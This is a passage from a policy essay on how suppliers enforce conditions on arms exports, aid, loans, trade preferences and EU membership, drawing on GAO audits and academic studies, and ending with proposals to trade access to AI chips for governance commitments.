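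These percentages don't measure how often weapons are misused, because officials choose transactions that already look doubtful and a buyer can fail a check just by not answering questions. The regional figures are also volatile. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 new checks, or 4 per cent of the total.

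After an unfavourable finding, the State Department can refuse the licence, remove the suspect party from it, add that party to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. The department has the most leverage before the weapons are delivered.

### Golden Sentry

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs Golden Sentry, and military staff at US embassies carry out most of the checks. Almost everything in a government sale receives at least routine monitoring. Embassy staff must observe at least one American-supplied item in the country each quarter, and they can do so during other work. GAO found that staff had completed one check by looking at a social media post of an aircraft being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration.

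Sensitive items, such as advanced air-to-air missiles and some night vision devices, receive enhanced monitoring. For most of them, US inspectors must certify the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then count every item by serial number each year and inspect the site's security. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

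DSCA also sends its own teams to review the embassy's work and the recipient's. It gives 60 days' formal notice and tells the embassy which items it wants to see, according to the *End Use Monitoring* chapter of its manual. Such visits are much better at finding careless bookkeeping than at catching a government that is trying to cheat. DSCA can order a more focused inspection if intelligence suggests a breach. In a war zone, it can let the recipient count its own weapons and submit the records.

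Embassy staff must report suspected breaches to the State Department, which investigates. If the president or Congress finds a substantial violation, the country becomes ineligible for further transfers until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. For sales, the president can avoid a cut-off by certifying that it would significantly harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding a violation. As with nuclear exports, the law provides for a severe penalty but gives the president some discretion not to impose it.

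### Knowing where a weapon is and knowing what it does

The two programmes mainly establish where an item is and who holds it. Officials from both departments told GAO that neither programme is meant to monitor how items are used, including possible human rights violations. The Defense Department said in a 2022 letter to GAO that its inspectors don't observe a recipient's military operations and so are unlikely to see misuse. It expected to learn of misuse from outside reports.

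It is easier to monitor where exported weapons are than how they are used. An inspector can count the missiles in a bunker once a year, and the count will probably still be accurate a month later. An airstrike takes minutes and happens where no inspector is present, and whether it was lawful may depend on what the commander knew about the target. Checks on the location of exported AI chips also don't show how the chips are used, and technology companies have the same problem when they ban military uses they cannot see.

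The choice of weapons for enhanced monitoring also reflects security concerns. DSCA's manual gives three criteria: loss of an American technological advantage, exposure of encryption, and diversion of portable weapons that terrorists could use. None concerns harm by the authorised owner. The manual lists bombs among the categories that receive routine monitoring, so night vision goggles may be monitored more closely than bombs. However, it does ask embassy staff to stay informed about how recipients use white phosphorus and cluster munitions in operations. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update*, a 2026 policy memorandum, made the selection process more formal and required a general, admiral or senior civilian to endorse each designation.

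GAO examined the consequences in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras by reviewing the departments' records of alleged misuse from 2017 to 2021, analysing their monitoring data and interviewing officials. The best-documented case began on 31 August 2018, when Guatemala's president, Jimmy Morales, announced the end of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission that was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven armed Jeeps that the United States had supplied to fight drug trafficking circled the US embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters.

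The two departments reviewed at least five allegations about these Jeeps but initially recorded only one, and neither opened a formal investigation. The Jeeps had come through a counter-narcotics programme that Golden Sentry did not cover. The State Department therefore concluded that it was not responsible for investigating, while the Defense Department said its role was only to report allegations to the State Department. Officials told GAO they would have responded the same way if Golden Sentry had covered the Jeeps. The departments also did not investigate a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles.

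Even the counting was incomplete in El Salvador, where embassy staff carried out enhanced checks on 35 items but missed another 268 because they wrongly thought the checks weren't required for those items.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates intervened against the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2015. For GAO's *Yemen* (2022), auditors analysed sales data and documents and interviewed officials in the United States and both Gulf countries. They found that the Defense Department had administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two governments in fiscal years 2015 through 2021. The UN estimated that the Saudi-led coalition carried out about 23,000 airstrikes from March 2015 to August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians. Yet the Defense Department had not reported any possible unauthorised use of American equipment, and the State Department could not show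 that it had investigated any.

In Yemen, the chance of detection, p, was very low for promises about how weapons would be used. Journalists and UN investigators publicly documented many strikes, but the US government lacked clear instructions for turning their reports into findings about a recipient's compliance.

In August 2023, the State Department introduced a procedure for assessing reports of civilian harm. By December 2024 it had received 617 reports but had not completed an investigation of any that it considered credible, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025). The procedure also did not accept reports from outside the US government, the most likely source of them. Just Security's *State's Program for Responding to Civilian Harm Caused by American Weapons* argued that the department should keep the procedure despite its failings. In December 2025, the department told GAO that it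 no longer used the procedure because it lacked resources, though it later added that it still tracks incidents to inform arms sales. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in May that an Inspector General had found that Defense Department officials were also effectively shutting down parts of their own programme to reduce civilian harm, possibly in violation of federal law.

Record-keeping has improved more. By June 2026, the Defense Department had made regional commands responsible for checking inventory data every quarter, and had set out how to assign investigations of equipment that Golden Sentry does not cover. But GAO still lists its 2022 recommendation that the department evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used as open. Officials' accounts of progress conflict. They told GAO that a study of the programme's scope was finished in 2025, but in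 December that year they described an evaluation as still under way.

### Overdue counts in Ukraine

Enhanced monitoring, which covers weapons such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, is supposed to be the part of the system that works best, but it fell behind in Ukraine. In January 2024, the Defense Department's Inspector General reported that, as of June 2023, inventory counts were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion in weapons there that required it, or 59 per cent by value. The US embassy had too few staff for the volume of deliveries, and they could not safely travel to the front.

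An overdue count does not mean that a weapon is missing, and the Inspector General did not try to establish whether any weapons had been diverted. But the embassy could not have given much assurance either way. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and expanded monitoring. Ukraine also had strong reasons to cooperate, because it needed the next delivery and a smuggling scandal could have weakened its support in Congress. A supplier with money, staff and a willing recipient can get much better at tracking where its weapons are, even during a war.

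### From suspicion to penalty

By February 2025, DSCA had recorded 158 possible violations of transfer agreements, most of them reported since 2019. GAO chose 12 incidents for closer study and interviewed embassy military staff in 10 countries. It found that the State Department had no fixed method or deadline for investigations. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. For 76 of the 158, the shared tracking system contained nothing about the status or findings of the State Department's investigation.

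In one case, an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile. The system listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember an alleged transfer of a US military vehicle to a terrorist organisation.

The law requires a report to Congress when a substantial violation "may have occurred". State Department officials said they typically waited to report until they had confirmed a violation, and they had reported only three since 2019. Vague terms also made violations harder to establish. In one case, the department decided that a partner had not misused an aircraft because the sale agreement did not clearly limit its use. India took advantage of similarly vague terms in 1974, when its suppliers had not defined "peaceful".

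GAO's findings show that q, the chance of punishment after detection, can be low simply because nobody has finished the paperwork. This should be easier to fix than a lack of political will. The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them all as open.

### Attaching human rights conditions

The Arms Export Control Act, the main law on American arms sales, does not specifically mention human rights and lists internal security as a legitimate purpose for the weapons. A government that uses them against protesters can therefore claim to be complying. Another law prohibits security assistance, including arms sales, to governments that consistently commit gross violations of human rights. Administrations have rarely invoked it because doing so means condemning an entire government, often a friendly one.

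The Leahy laws bar US training and other assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if officials find credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or an extrajudicial killing. Before a unit receives assistance, the US embassy collects the unit's name, and usually its commander's, and searches the embassy's records. Officials in Washington can then check government databases, press coverage and reports by human rights groups. A barred unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

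This makes punishment easier for the supplier, because it can exclude one battalion and keep working with the rest of the army. But vetting covers only a unit's past conduct, not what it does with the weapons later. It also works better for a training course with a list of participants than for a shipload of ammunition that an army distributes itself. The Leahy laws do not cover commercial sales, and the State Department has generally not applied them to weapons that governments buy with their own money, which leaves out most arms exports to rich customers such as Saudi Arabia.

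Israel's case shows how much the test for restoring eligibility matters. In April 2024, the State Department announced that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the Gaza war. None lost its eligibility, because the department accepted that Israel had dealt adequately with the violations by four of the units, and in August it reached the same conclusion about the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda battalion.

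National Security Memorandum 20, which President Joe Biden issued on 8 February 2024, required recipients of American weapons to give credible written assurances that they would follow international humanitarian law when using them and would not arbitrarily restrict US-supported humanitarian aid. Countries in active conflict had 45 days to provide these assurances. If an assurance came into doubt, officials had 45 days to assess it and propose a response, which could include suspending transfers.

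The administration's first report under the memorandum, in May 2024, covered seven countries in conflict and accepted the assurances of all seven. On Israel, the report found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practice for protecting civilians. It also found that Israel was not then blocking aid, despite "deep concerns" about its conduct. The Intercept (2024) noted that the report proposed no change in policy. The administration said that it lacked complete information about whether American weapons had been used in particular strikes, which neither Blue Lantern nor Golden Sentry was designed to collect.

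According to GAO, the State Department did not pause any transfer because of the memorandum. Biden separately held back a shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 over Israel's plans to attack Rafah. President Donald Trump released the largest of those bombs in January 2025 and rescinded the memorandum the following month, about a year after it was issued.

### Saudi Arabia, 2018 to 2025

US arms sales to Saudi Arabia show how a suspension can begin and end. On 9 August 2018, the Saudi-led coalition bombed a school bus in northern Yemen, killing 40 children. Fragments at the site showed that the bomb was American-made, and in September the coalition admitted that the strike was a mistake. That month, the State Department still certified to Congress that the Saudi and Emirati governments were trying to reduce harm to civilians. It never submitted the next two certifications Congress had asked for,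 and GAO reports that the department does not consider them legally required.

The pressure grew after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. In November, the United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft in flight. But in May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to bypass Congress and approve about $8 billion of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan. Congress voted to block the sales in July. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

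On 4 February 2021, Biden announced an end to American support for offensive operations in Yemen, "including relevant arms sales", and his administration stopped two sales of precision-guided bombs. It kept selling weapons it classed as defensive, including $650 million of air-to-air missiles that November. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued that the distinction meant little while American contractors still supplied spare parts and maintenance. In July 2022, Biden travelled to Saudi Arabia to restore relations, as WTOP (2022) had reported he would. The administration lifted the ban on offensive weapons in August 2024, and in May 2025 Trump announced a $142 billion Saudi arms package.

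A lack of leverage does not explain this history well. Saudi Arabia's air force relied heavily on American aircraft, parts and technicians, and switching to Russian or Chinese equipment would have taken many years. In the model's terms, V − A was large. But the United States also wanted Saudi help against Iran and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more Saudi oil. A suspension put those aims at risk and upset arms manufacturers and their workers. Saudi leaders could expect an American president to eventually want something from them more than he wanted to maintain the ban.

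The condition may still have worked despite the reversal. A truce began in Yemen in April 2022, and Saudi airstrikes there had largely stopped by the time the ban ended. US officials said in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had met its commitments. A supplier that never lifts a penalty gives the recipient no reason to improve. But Saudi Arabia had other reasons to stop, including a military stalemate and Houthi missile attacks on its cities, so it is hard to say how much the ban contributed.

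### Pressure out of public view

Officials who run these programmes could reasonably object that public suspensions are a poor measure of enforcement. The public usually hears nothing when the State Department refuses a licence or lets an application stall, and some buyers never apply because they expect a refusal. In its 2022 letter, the Defense Department wrote that consultations with the recipient typically resolve concerns, and that many breaches come from misunderstandings about when to ask permission. It also relied on recipients' "strong self-interest" in receiving future transfers, the same incentive that makes delivery in instalments useful to a supplier.

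Some of this quiet enforcement has become public. GAO found that the State Department had paused security assistance to one unnamed country after an unauthorised transfer and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In Guatemala, the Defense Department stopped equipping and training the task forces that held the Jeeps, and it kept another 38 Jeeps in storage. It had no authority to take back the Jeeps it had already delivered.

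So the number of public suspensions understates how often breaches have consequences. But other recipients don't see quiet penalties and may conclude that breaches go unpunished. GAO's evidence also suggests that officials often don't apply such pressure. While the 12 incidents it studied were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and officials may have raised them privately. But the State Department could not produce a record of findings or actions for 10 of the 12, and its staff had to search old emails to answer the auditors' questions. An official deciding on a country's next purchase might therefore not know about earlier incidents.

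## Conditions on aid, loans and trade

Lenders and aid donors have made far more conditional bargains than reactor sellers, so researchers can compare hundreds of cases. The conditions mostly concern economic policy and human rights, and breaches are often easy to see. A government cannot hide for long that it has kept a tariff or banned an opposition party. In the model above, p is therefore usually high, and the results depend mainly on q, the chance that the supplier punishes a breach, and V − A, what the recipient would lose.

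Suppliers have used four main designs:

| Design | What the recipient must do | Who judges | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank | Promise policy changes, such as cutting a budget deficit or selling state companies | The lender's staff and board | Later instalments, if the lender withholds them |
| Grants from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency | Score above the median for its income group on control of corruption, and on at least half the indicators in each of three categories | Outside organisations supply the scores, and the MCC's board decides | Eligibility for large grants lasting several years |
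| EU trade preferences for developing countries | Respect human and labour rights; under the GSP+ scheme, also ratify and apply 27 international conventions | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object | Import duties on some or all exports |
| EU membership | Establish stable democracy and a market economy, and adopt EU law | The Commission reports, and every member state must agree | Delay or exclusion before entry, and weaker penalties afterwards |

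### Loans in return for promises

In the 1980s, aid agencies moved much of their money from roads and dams to "structural adjustment" loans, which supported changes in policy. A government might promise to lower tariffs or privatise companies, and the lender would pay in instalments as the government made the changes. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) studied up to 220 such programmes, backed by World Bank loans completed between 1980 and 1995.

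They relied on the Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its management, to judge whether each programme had succeeded. The evaluators asked whether reform had really happened, since a government can meet a list of minor conditions without changing much. Their judgements fit the economic data reasonably well. From the start of a programme to three years after its end, inflation fell by about 33 percentage points more in the successful programmes than in the failed ones.

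Of the 182 loans with nearly complete data, 117 succeeded and 65 failed. The Bank had designed both groups in much the same way. Successful loans averaged 45 conditions and $160 million, and failed ones 44 conditions and $153 million. The borrowing governments differed more. Half of those with successful loans had won democratic elections, compared with a third of those with failed loans, and government crises were nearly three times as frequent during failed programmes.

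Dollar and Svensson could predict 75 per cent of outcomes from whether voters had elected the government, how long it had been in power, and how stable and ethnically divided the country was. That is only a modest improvement on always guessing "success", which would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. But the estimated differences between governments were large. A recently elected government had about a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had ruled for 13 years.

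Bank staff spent almost 50 per cent more time supervising failed loans than successful ones. Managers send more help to loans in trouble, so this gap does not show that supervision did harm. To isolate the effect of staff time, Dollar and Svensson used differences that came from factors such as a country's region and population, which affected how the Bank allocated staff but apparently not whether reform succeeded. They found no detectable effect from either preparation or supervision, and concluded that donors should look for reformers instead of trying to create them.

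The test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from supervision. It also could not show whether the loans themselves helped, because almost every government that attempted reform in this period received aid. A loan might still keep a government that wants to reform in office long enough to complete its reforms.

### Why lenders pay after a broken promise

According to Dollar and Svensson, lenders paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2010) recount in *Does Conditionality Work?* that Kenya agreed to agricultural reform four times in 15 years and backtracked each time after receiving the money.

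Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, found no link between a country's reform effort and the share of promised aid it received. In his explanation, an agency budgets a sum for each country in advance. If the country then breaks its promise, the official responsible can pay anyway or leave the money unspent. Unspent money attracts questions from the agency's board and may lead to a smaller allocation next year. By the time anyone evaluates the reform, the official has usually moved to another job.

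A donor's concern for poor people makes the problem worse, because the donor will be reluctant to withhold money they need and the recipient government knows this. Voters are also unlikely to punish the aid agency for bad results. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) points out that the taxpayers who pay for aid live in a different country from the people it is meant to help, so the usual complaints about a bad public service never reach the politicians who fund it.

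Svensson proposes promising a total sum to a group of countries and dividing it later according to their relative performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 million would do 30 units of good in a country that has broken its promise and 50 in a neighbour that has reformed. An aid official whose only alternative is to leave the money unspent will pay the promise-breaker, because 30 units is better than none. If the money can go to the neighbour instead, refusing does more good than paying, so the threat to withhold aid becomes credible without the official having to become tougher. A chip company with more orders than it can fill can similarly refuse one customer and sell to the next.

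But a common pool does not remove political pressure. Öhler and colleagues cite several studies that found the IMF and World Bank enforced conditions less strictly on countries that were friendly with the United States or important to it. The US government is the largest shareholder in both. As with arms sales to Saudi Arabia, some recipients could count on the supplier wanting something else from them.

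### Paying for past performance

The Millennium Challenge Corporation was meant to reward governments for what they had already done. President George W. Bush announced it in 2002 and promised $5 billion a year on top of existing aid. When the corporation opened in 2004, it ranked poor countries on 16 indicators from outside sources, covering political rights and governance, spending on health and education, and economic policy. A country below the median on control of corruption could not normally qualify, however well it did on the other indicators.

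Öhler and colleagues tested whether this gave governments a reason to fight corruption. They expected the offer to matter most to countries just below the median, which could qualify with a modest improvement. They compared 15 of these countries with 47 other poor countries, using a World Bank index of how well a country controls corruption. If T is the average score of the 15 and C is the average score of the 47, their main estimate was:

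Effect = [(T₂₀₀₄ − T₂₀₀₂) − (T₂₀₀₂ − T₂₀₀₀)] − [(C₂₀₀₄ − C₂₀₀₂) − (C₂₀₀₂ − C₂₀₀₀)]

The first bracket is the change in the 15 countries' trend after the announcement. Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that other poor countries shared.

The effect was positive and statistically significant. Scores in the 15 countries had been falling and began to rise, while scores in the comparison group did the opposite. When the researchers compared 2002–2006 with 1998–2002, the effect was about as large as the difference in scores between Uganda and Nigeria.

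The estimated effect was smaller for 2004–2006 and smaller again for 2006–2008. Öhler and colleagues suggest that governments lost confidence in the reward. The first grant agreement took effect only in July 2005, and by 2010 the MCC's annual budget was $1.1 billion, far below the original promise. The offer also had no detectable effect on the most corrupt quarter of countries, which had little hope of qualifying. Countries already just above the median seem to have done little more either. They had some reason to relax, because the MCC rarely suspended a country once it had qualified and usually sent a letter asking for a plan to correct the problem instead.

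The early success may be overstated. The index measures perceptions of corruption, which may improve when a government has only announced an anti-corruption campaign. Scores in the 15 countries had also dropped just before the announcement, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Still, the pattern is consistent with governments responding to rewards that are large, close and likely to arrive.

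### Cambodia loses part of its trade preferences

With trade preferences, by contrast, the recipient gets the benefit first and can lose it later. Under Everything But Arms, the EU charges no duties on imports from the world's least developed countries, except on weapons and ammunition. In return, these countries must respect human and labour rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020).

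Cambodia sold €5.4 billion of goods a year to the EU, and EUbusiness reported that €5.2 billion of this entered under the scheme. In November 2017, Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party. The governing party won every seat in parliament the following July.

The Commission opened a withdrawal procedure in February 2019. According to FIDH's *Cambodia* (2020), it wanted Cambodia to restore the political rights of opposition members and to repeal or revise its laws on political parties and non-governmental organisations. In a November 2019 report to the government, the Commission found serious and systematic violations of the rights to political participation, free expression and free association. It also credited Cambodia in that report with real progress on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar industry, according to the European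 Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020).

On 12 February 2020, the Commission decided to withdraw part of Cambodia's trade preferences from 12 August. It was the first withdrawal under Everything But Arms, and it covered about €1 billion, or a fifth, of Cambodia's yearly exports to the EU, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Why Cambodia?* (2020). The products included sugar cane, travel goods, some footwear and simple garments such as T-shirts. Bicycles and more valuable clothing, which take more skill to make, stayed duty-free because the Commission wanted to limit the damage to Cambodia's development, the law firm DFDL explained in *Cambodia Alert* (2020).

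DFDL put the new duties at 1.7 to 12 per cent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/550* (2020) also withdrew the reduced rates that the EU offers developing countries in general, for all the affected products except sugar cane. Even at the top rate, duties on €1 billion of goods would come to €120 million a year. The total loss could be larger if European buyers moved their orders to other countries.

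The government made concessions where it was easiest to do so. It amended its trade union law while the EU was threatening to withdraw trade preferences, but the ITUC's *Partial withdrawal of EU's Everything But Arms trade preference* found that the new version still fell short of international labour standards and that prosecutions of union leaders continued. The government made no concessions on political rights. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2020) urged it to lift the ban on the opposition party and drop the charges against the party's leader, Kem Sokha. Instead, a court convicted Kem Sokha of treason in March 2023, and the authorities barred the strongest remaining opposition party from that July's election. Cambodia had signed a free trade agreement with China in October 2020, two months after the EU's duties began.

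The model accounts for most of this. For a government that might lose a fair election, C, the cost of complying, was the loss of power. A partial withdrawal of preferences could not match that, and a full withdrawal might not have either. A full withdrawal would also have hurt garment workers much more than ministers. The EU did not apply the scheme evenly. Myanmar kept its preferences after its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country in 2017, so Cambodian leaders could argue that the penalty had more to do with politics than with rights.

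### Do enforceable rights clauses work?

Many trade agreements mention human rights, but only some allow a party to suspend benefits over a violation. In 2005 the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared the two kinds, using data on repression in 176 states from 1976 to 2001. Countries in at least one agreement with an enforceable clause were more likely to become less repressive the following year. A government in the second-worst of five categories of repression was only about 6 percentage points more likely to move to a better one if it belonged to such an agreement. Unenforceable clauses and human rights treaties had no significant effect.

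Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, suspected that Hafner-Burton had the order of events wrong. A government that expects to torture prisoners has good reason to refuse a hard clause, under which it could lose trade, so perhaps only governments that already meant to respect human rights sign up. They collected data on 249 agreements and 174 countries up to 2009, and at first found the same link as Hafner-Burton between hard clauses and less repression. They then matched observations of countries with a hard clause to observations of countries without one that had similar levels of trade, democracy and treaty ratification. In the matched data, the effect disappeared.

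This is a serious challenge, but it does not settle the question. The margin of error after matching was wide enough to include the effect they found before matching. They also assume in their explanation that governments can choose an equally good agreement without the clause. But since 1995, the EU's policy has been to include a human rights clause in its general agreements with other countries, so its partners have less choice.

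Case studies can show a government changing course under pressure, although the reasons are often mixed. In 1999 President Bill Clinton said he intended to restore US trade preferences to Mauritania, which had created a government office whose tasks included addressing slavery. But as ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* notes, Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. It is unclear which of these steps the United States was rewarding. President Donald Trump introduced the same ambiguity in 2026 when he tied nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia to recognition of Israel.

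### Joining the European Union

EU membership is a much larger reward than a loan or a tariff cut, because it brings subsidies, access to the single market and a vote on the rules. Ten formerly communist countries joined in 2004 and 2007 after years of changing their laws to qualify. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) drew on case studies from many countries and policy areas and found that the success of the EU's conditions depended on how credible they were and on how much a government stood to lose at home by adopting the rules.

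*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) describes two requirements for the EU's membership conditions to be credible. A candidate must believe that the EU will keep it out if it fails to comply and let it in if it succeeds. The two can conflict, because a supplier that needs little from a recipient can easily refuse it, but the recipient may then doubt that the supplier will ever deliver. The EU met both requirements before 2004. Governments adopted EU rules selectively until the EU offered them membership, and much more thoroughly afterwards.

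The promise of EU membership weakened for both Turkey and Macedonia. Turkey improved its democratic record early in the process, then went backwards as opposition to its membership grew within the EU and vetoes froze about half of the negotiating chapters. Greece blocked talks with Macedonia over the country's name. Macedonia gave in and became North Macedonia in 2019, but France and then Bulgaria blocked the talks for other reasons. This is the risk s in the model above, that a recipient complies and does not get the access.

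New members mostly kept complying with the EU's market rules after they joined, although Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to slip once the EU had granted its main reward, membership. Between 2008 and 2015, most new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. This may be partly because the Commission can take members to court over these rules and the court can impose fines. Several of the new members had also set up offices to apply EU law before they joined, and those countries complied better afterwards.

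Compliance with democratic conditions was much less secure. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened the checks on it. The EU can suspend a member's rights for this, but only after all the other members agree that a serious breach exists, so two offenders can protect each other. The EU had more success when a measure also broke an ordinary EU law. For instance, it forced Hungary to reverse a cut in judges' retirement age, but most of the judges received compensation instead of getting their jobs back.

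The EU has since adopted a stronger penalty, a 2020 regulation that lets it withhold funds from a member whose breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 it used this power to suspend €6.3 billion for Hungary. A year later the Commission released about €10 billion that it had blocked under other rules, saying that Hungary had reformed its courts. The release came the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary not to veto membership talks with Ukraine, so Hungary could still bargain despite the stronger penalty.

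### When a rival donor appears

During the Cold War, an African ruler who lost Western aid could often turn to the Soviet Union, so Western governments tolerated a good deal from their allies. In a 2004 study, the political scientist Thad Dunning argued that threats to cut aid over democracy became believable only when the Cold War ended. He examined sub-Saharan African countries from 1975 to 1997 and found a small positive link between aid and democracy, but only after 1986, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the continent.

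The timing fits his argument, but communist governments also fell across Eastern Europe in those years, and economic crises weakened many African rulers regardless of what donors did. Stephen Knack, then at the World Bank, published a study in the same year that covered a larger group of countries from several regions between 1975 and 2000. He found no evidence that aid promoted democracy.

China later became a different kind of rival, offering loans without demanding economic or political reform. Diego Hernandez (2017) found that between 1980 and 2013 the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans to African countries where China also provided finance. In the model's terms, Chinese money raised A, the value of the recipient's best alternative, and the Bank lowered C so that the recipient would still sign.

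The Bank may have achieved just as much with fewer conditions. In Dollar and Svensson's data, successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions, so some of those it dropped may have had little effect. The Bank was also cutting conditions generally in the 2000s, after years of criticism, which makes China's influence harder to isolate. Chris Humphrey and Katharina Michaelowa (2019) studied how much African countries borrowed and found little general sign that Chinese finance was displacing loans from the World Bank or the African Development Bank. A Chinese loan for a railway, for example, does not replace a World Bank loan that supports a government's budget.

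How much a rival matters therefore depends on how closely its offer matches the original. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier considered China and Russia weak competitors to the EU in the western Balkans, because in 2016 the EU accounted for almost 75 per cent of the region's trade, compared with 5.5 per cent for China and 4.7 per cent for Russia. Neither could offer anything like EU membership. Reforms slowed there anyway, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute to doubts about the EU's promise and the high cost of its conditions. A supplier can therefore lose influence even when no rival takes its customers. Other evidence still suggests that alternatives matter. Öhler and colleagues cite research that partly attributes successful reform in Botswana, South Korea and Taiwan to their having a single dominant donor.

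### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Trump froze most American foreign aid. His administration then cancelled more than 80 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main US aid agency, and closed the agency that July. In April 2025 it also moved to end most of the Millennium Challenge Corporation's programmes, although it later let some continue. Britain announced that it would gradually cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and Germany and France also cut aid.

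A donor that has already stopped paying cannot threaten to withhold payment. The cuts also weakened conditional bargains more widely, because they fell on countries that had kept their promises as well as those that had not. Many of the MCC's partners lost money even though it had chosen them for good performance. Governments now have reason to assume a higher s when any US administration offers aid for reform, so they have less reason to comply.

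The remaining lenders may have gained influence. If American and British grants disappear, a finance minister has fewer alternatives to the World Bank, the IMF or China, so A is lower for whatever each of them offers. The United States has also begun to offer aid on different terms. In December 2025 it promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion for health over five years, and Kenya agreed to increase its own health spending by $850 million. Governments that have just lost aid may accept such terms quickly, but they also have more reason to look for other suppliers before the next cut.

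### The objection that conditions override domestic choice

Many people who work in development dislike conditions, according to the essay *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?*, although politicians and commentators tend to favour them. One objection is that conditions can move decisions from voters to foreign officials. If a parliament has to sell the water company to get a loan, citizens who object cannot vote out the officials who required the sale. A government may be formally free to refuse, but that freedom means little if it cannot pay for food imports without the loan.

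Dollar and Svensson reply that a government may want the condition. A finance minister who plans to cut a subsidy expects powerful groups to demand it back, and can resist them more easily if restoring it would mean losing a loan. The condition then helps the government carry out its own policy, much as World Trade Organization membership commits it to low tariffs. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier similarly argue that governments seeking EU membership sometimes used EU demands to overcome domestic resistance to reforms they already favoured.

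This reply works only for governments that wanted the reform, and only if lenders are selective. Lenders still paid out the money for most failed programmes, so a loan did little to convince investors that a government was bound by its promises. For unwilling governments, the evidence suggests that conditions seldom override domestic politics for long. Kenya, for example, took the money and kept its policies. That weakens the claim that lenders dictate policy, but it does little to justify the loans.

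The objection has less force against conditions that protect people's ability to choose. The EU was asking Cambodia's government to let Cambodians vote for the opposition, though the government could still call this interference in its affairs. A better argument against the EU's action is that it put garment workers' jobs at risk over decisions they had not made. Suppliers can reduce the conflict by setting fewer conditions and judging results instead of prescribing policies. The essay on aid conditions recommends long-term, predictable support, linked to long-term outcomes, for countries whose policies are likely to benefit the poor. A government would then be freer to decide how to achieve those outcomes, but the supplier would have to wait longer to find out whether the government had succeeded.

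## Proposals to trade access to AI for commitments

Since 2023, several writers have proposed international agreements that would give countries access to AI in return for commitments. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggested that the United States and its allies share AI with countries that regulate its most dangerous forms. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) called for a coalition of democracies whose members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed reserving the best chips for countries with a similar certificate.

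| Proposal | What members get | What they promise | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Chips, models and other help, mainly from the United States and its allies | To regulate dangerous AI, share benefits and keep high-risk AI from non-members | Experts from a central body, other members, and powerful states' intelligence services | Expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier chips and models |
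| Coalition of democracies | Chips, chipmaking equipment, economic benefits and joint defence | To coordinate safety rules, deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression | Not specified | Not specified |
| International AI Organization | Access to other members' markets and, optionally, their chips | To license AI developers and data centres to an agreed standard | The organisation, which certifies each country's regulation | Loss of certification, and so of markets and possibly chips |
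| Secure Chips Agreement | State-of-the-art chips | To regulate frontier AI and track chips | An international agency modelled on the IAEA | No large purchases of new chips until the country complies again |

### Chips for Peace

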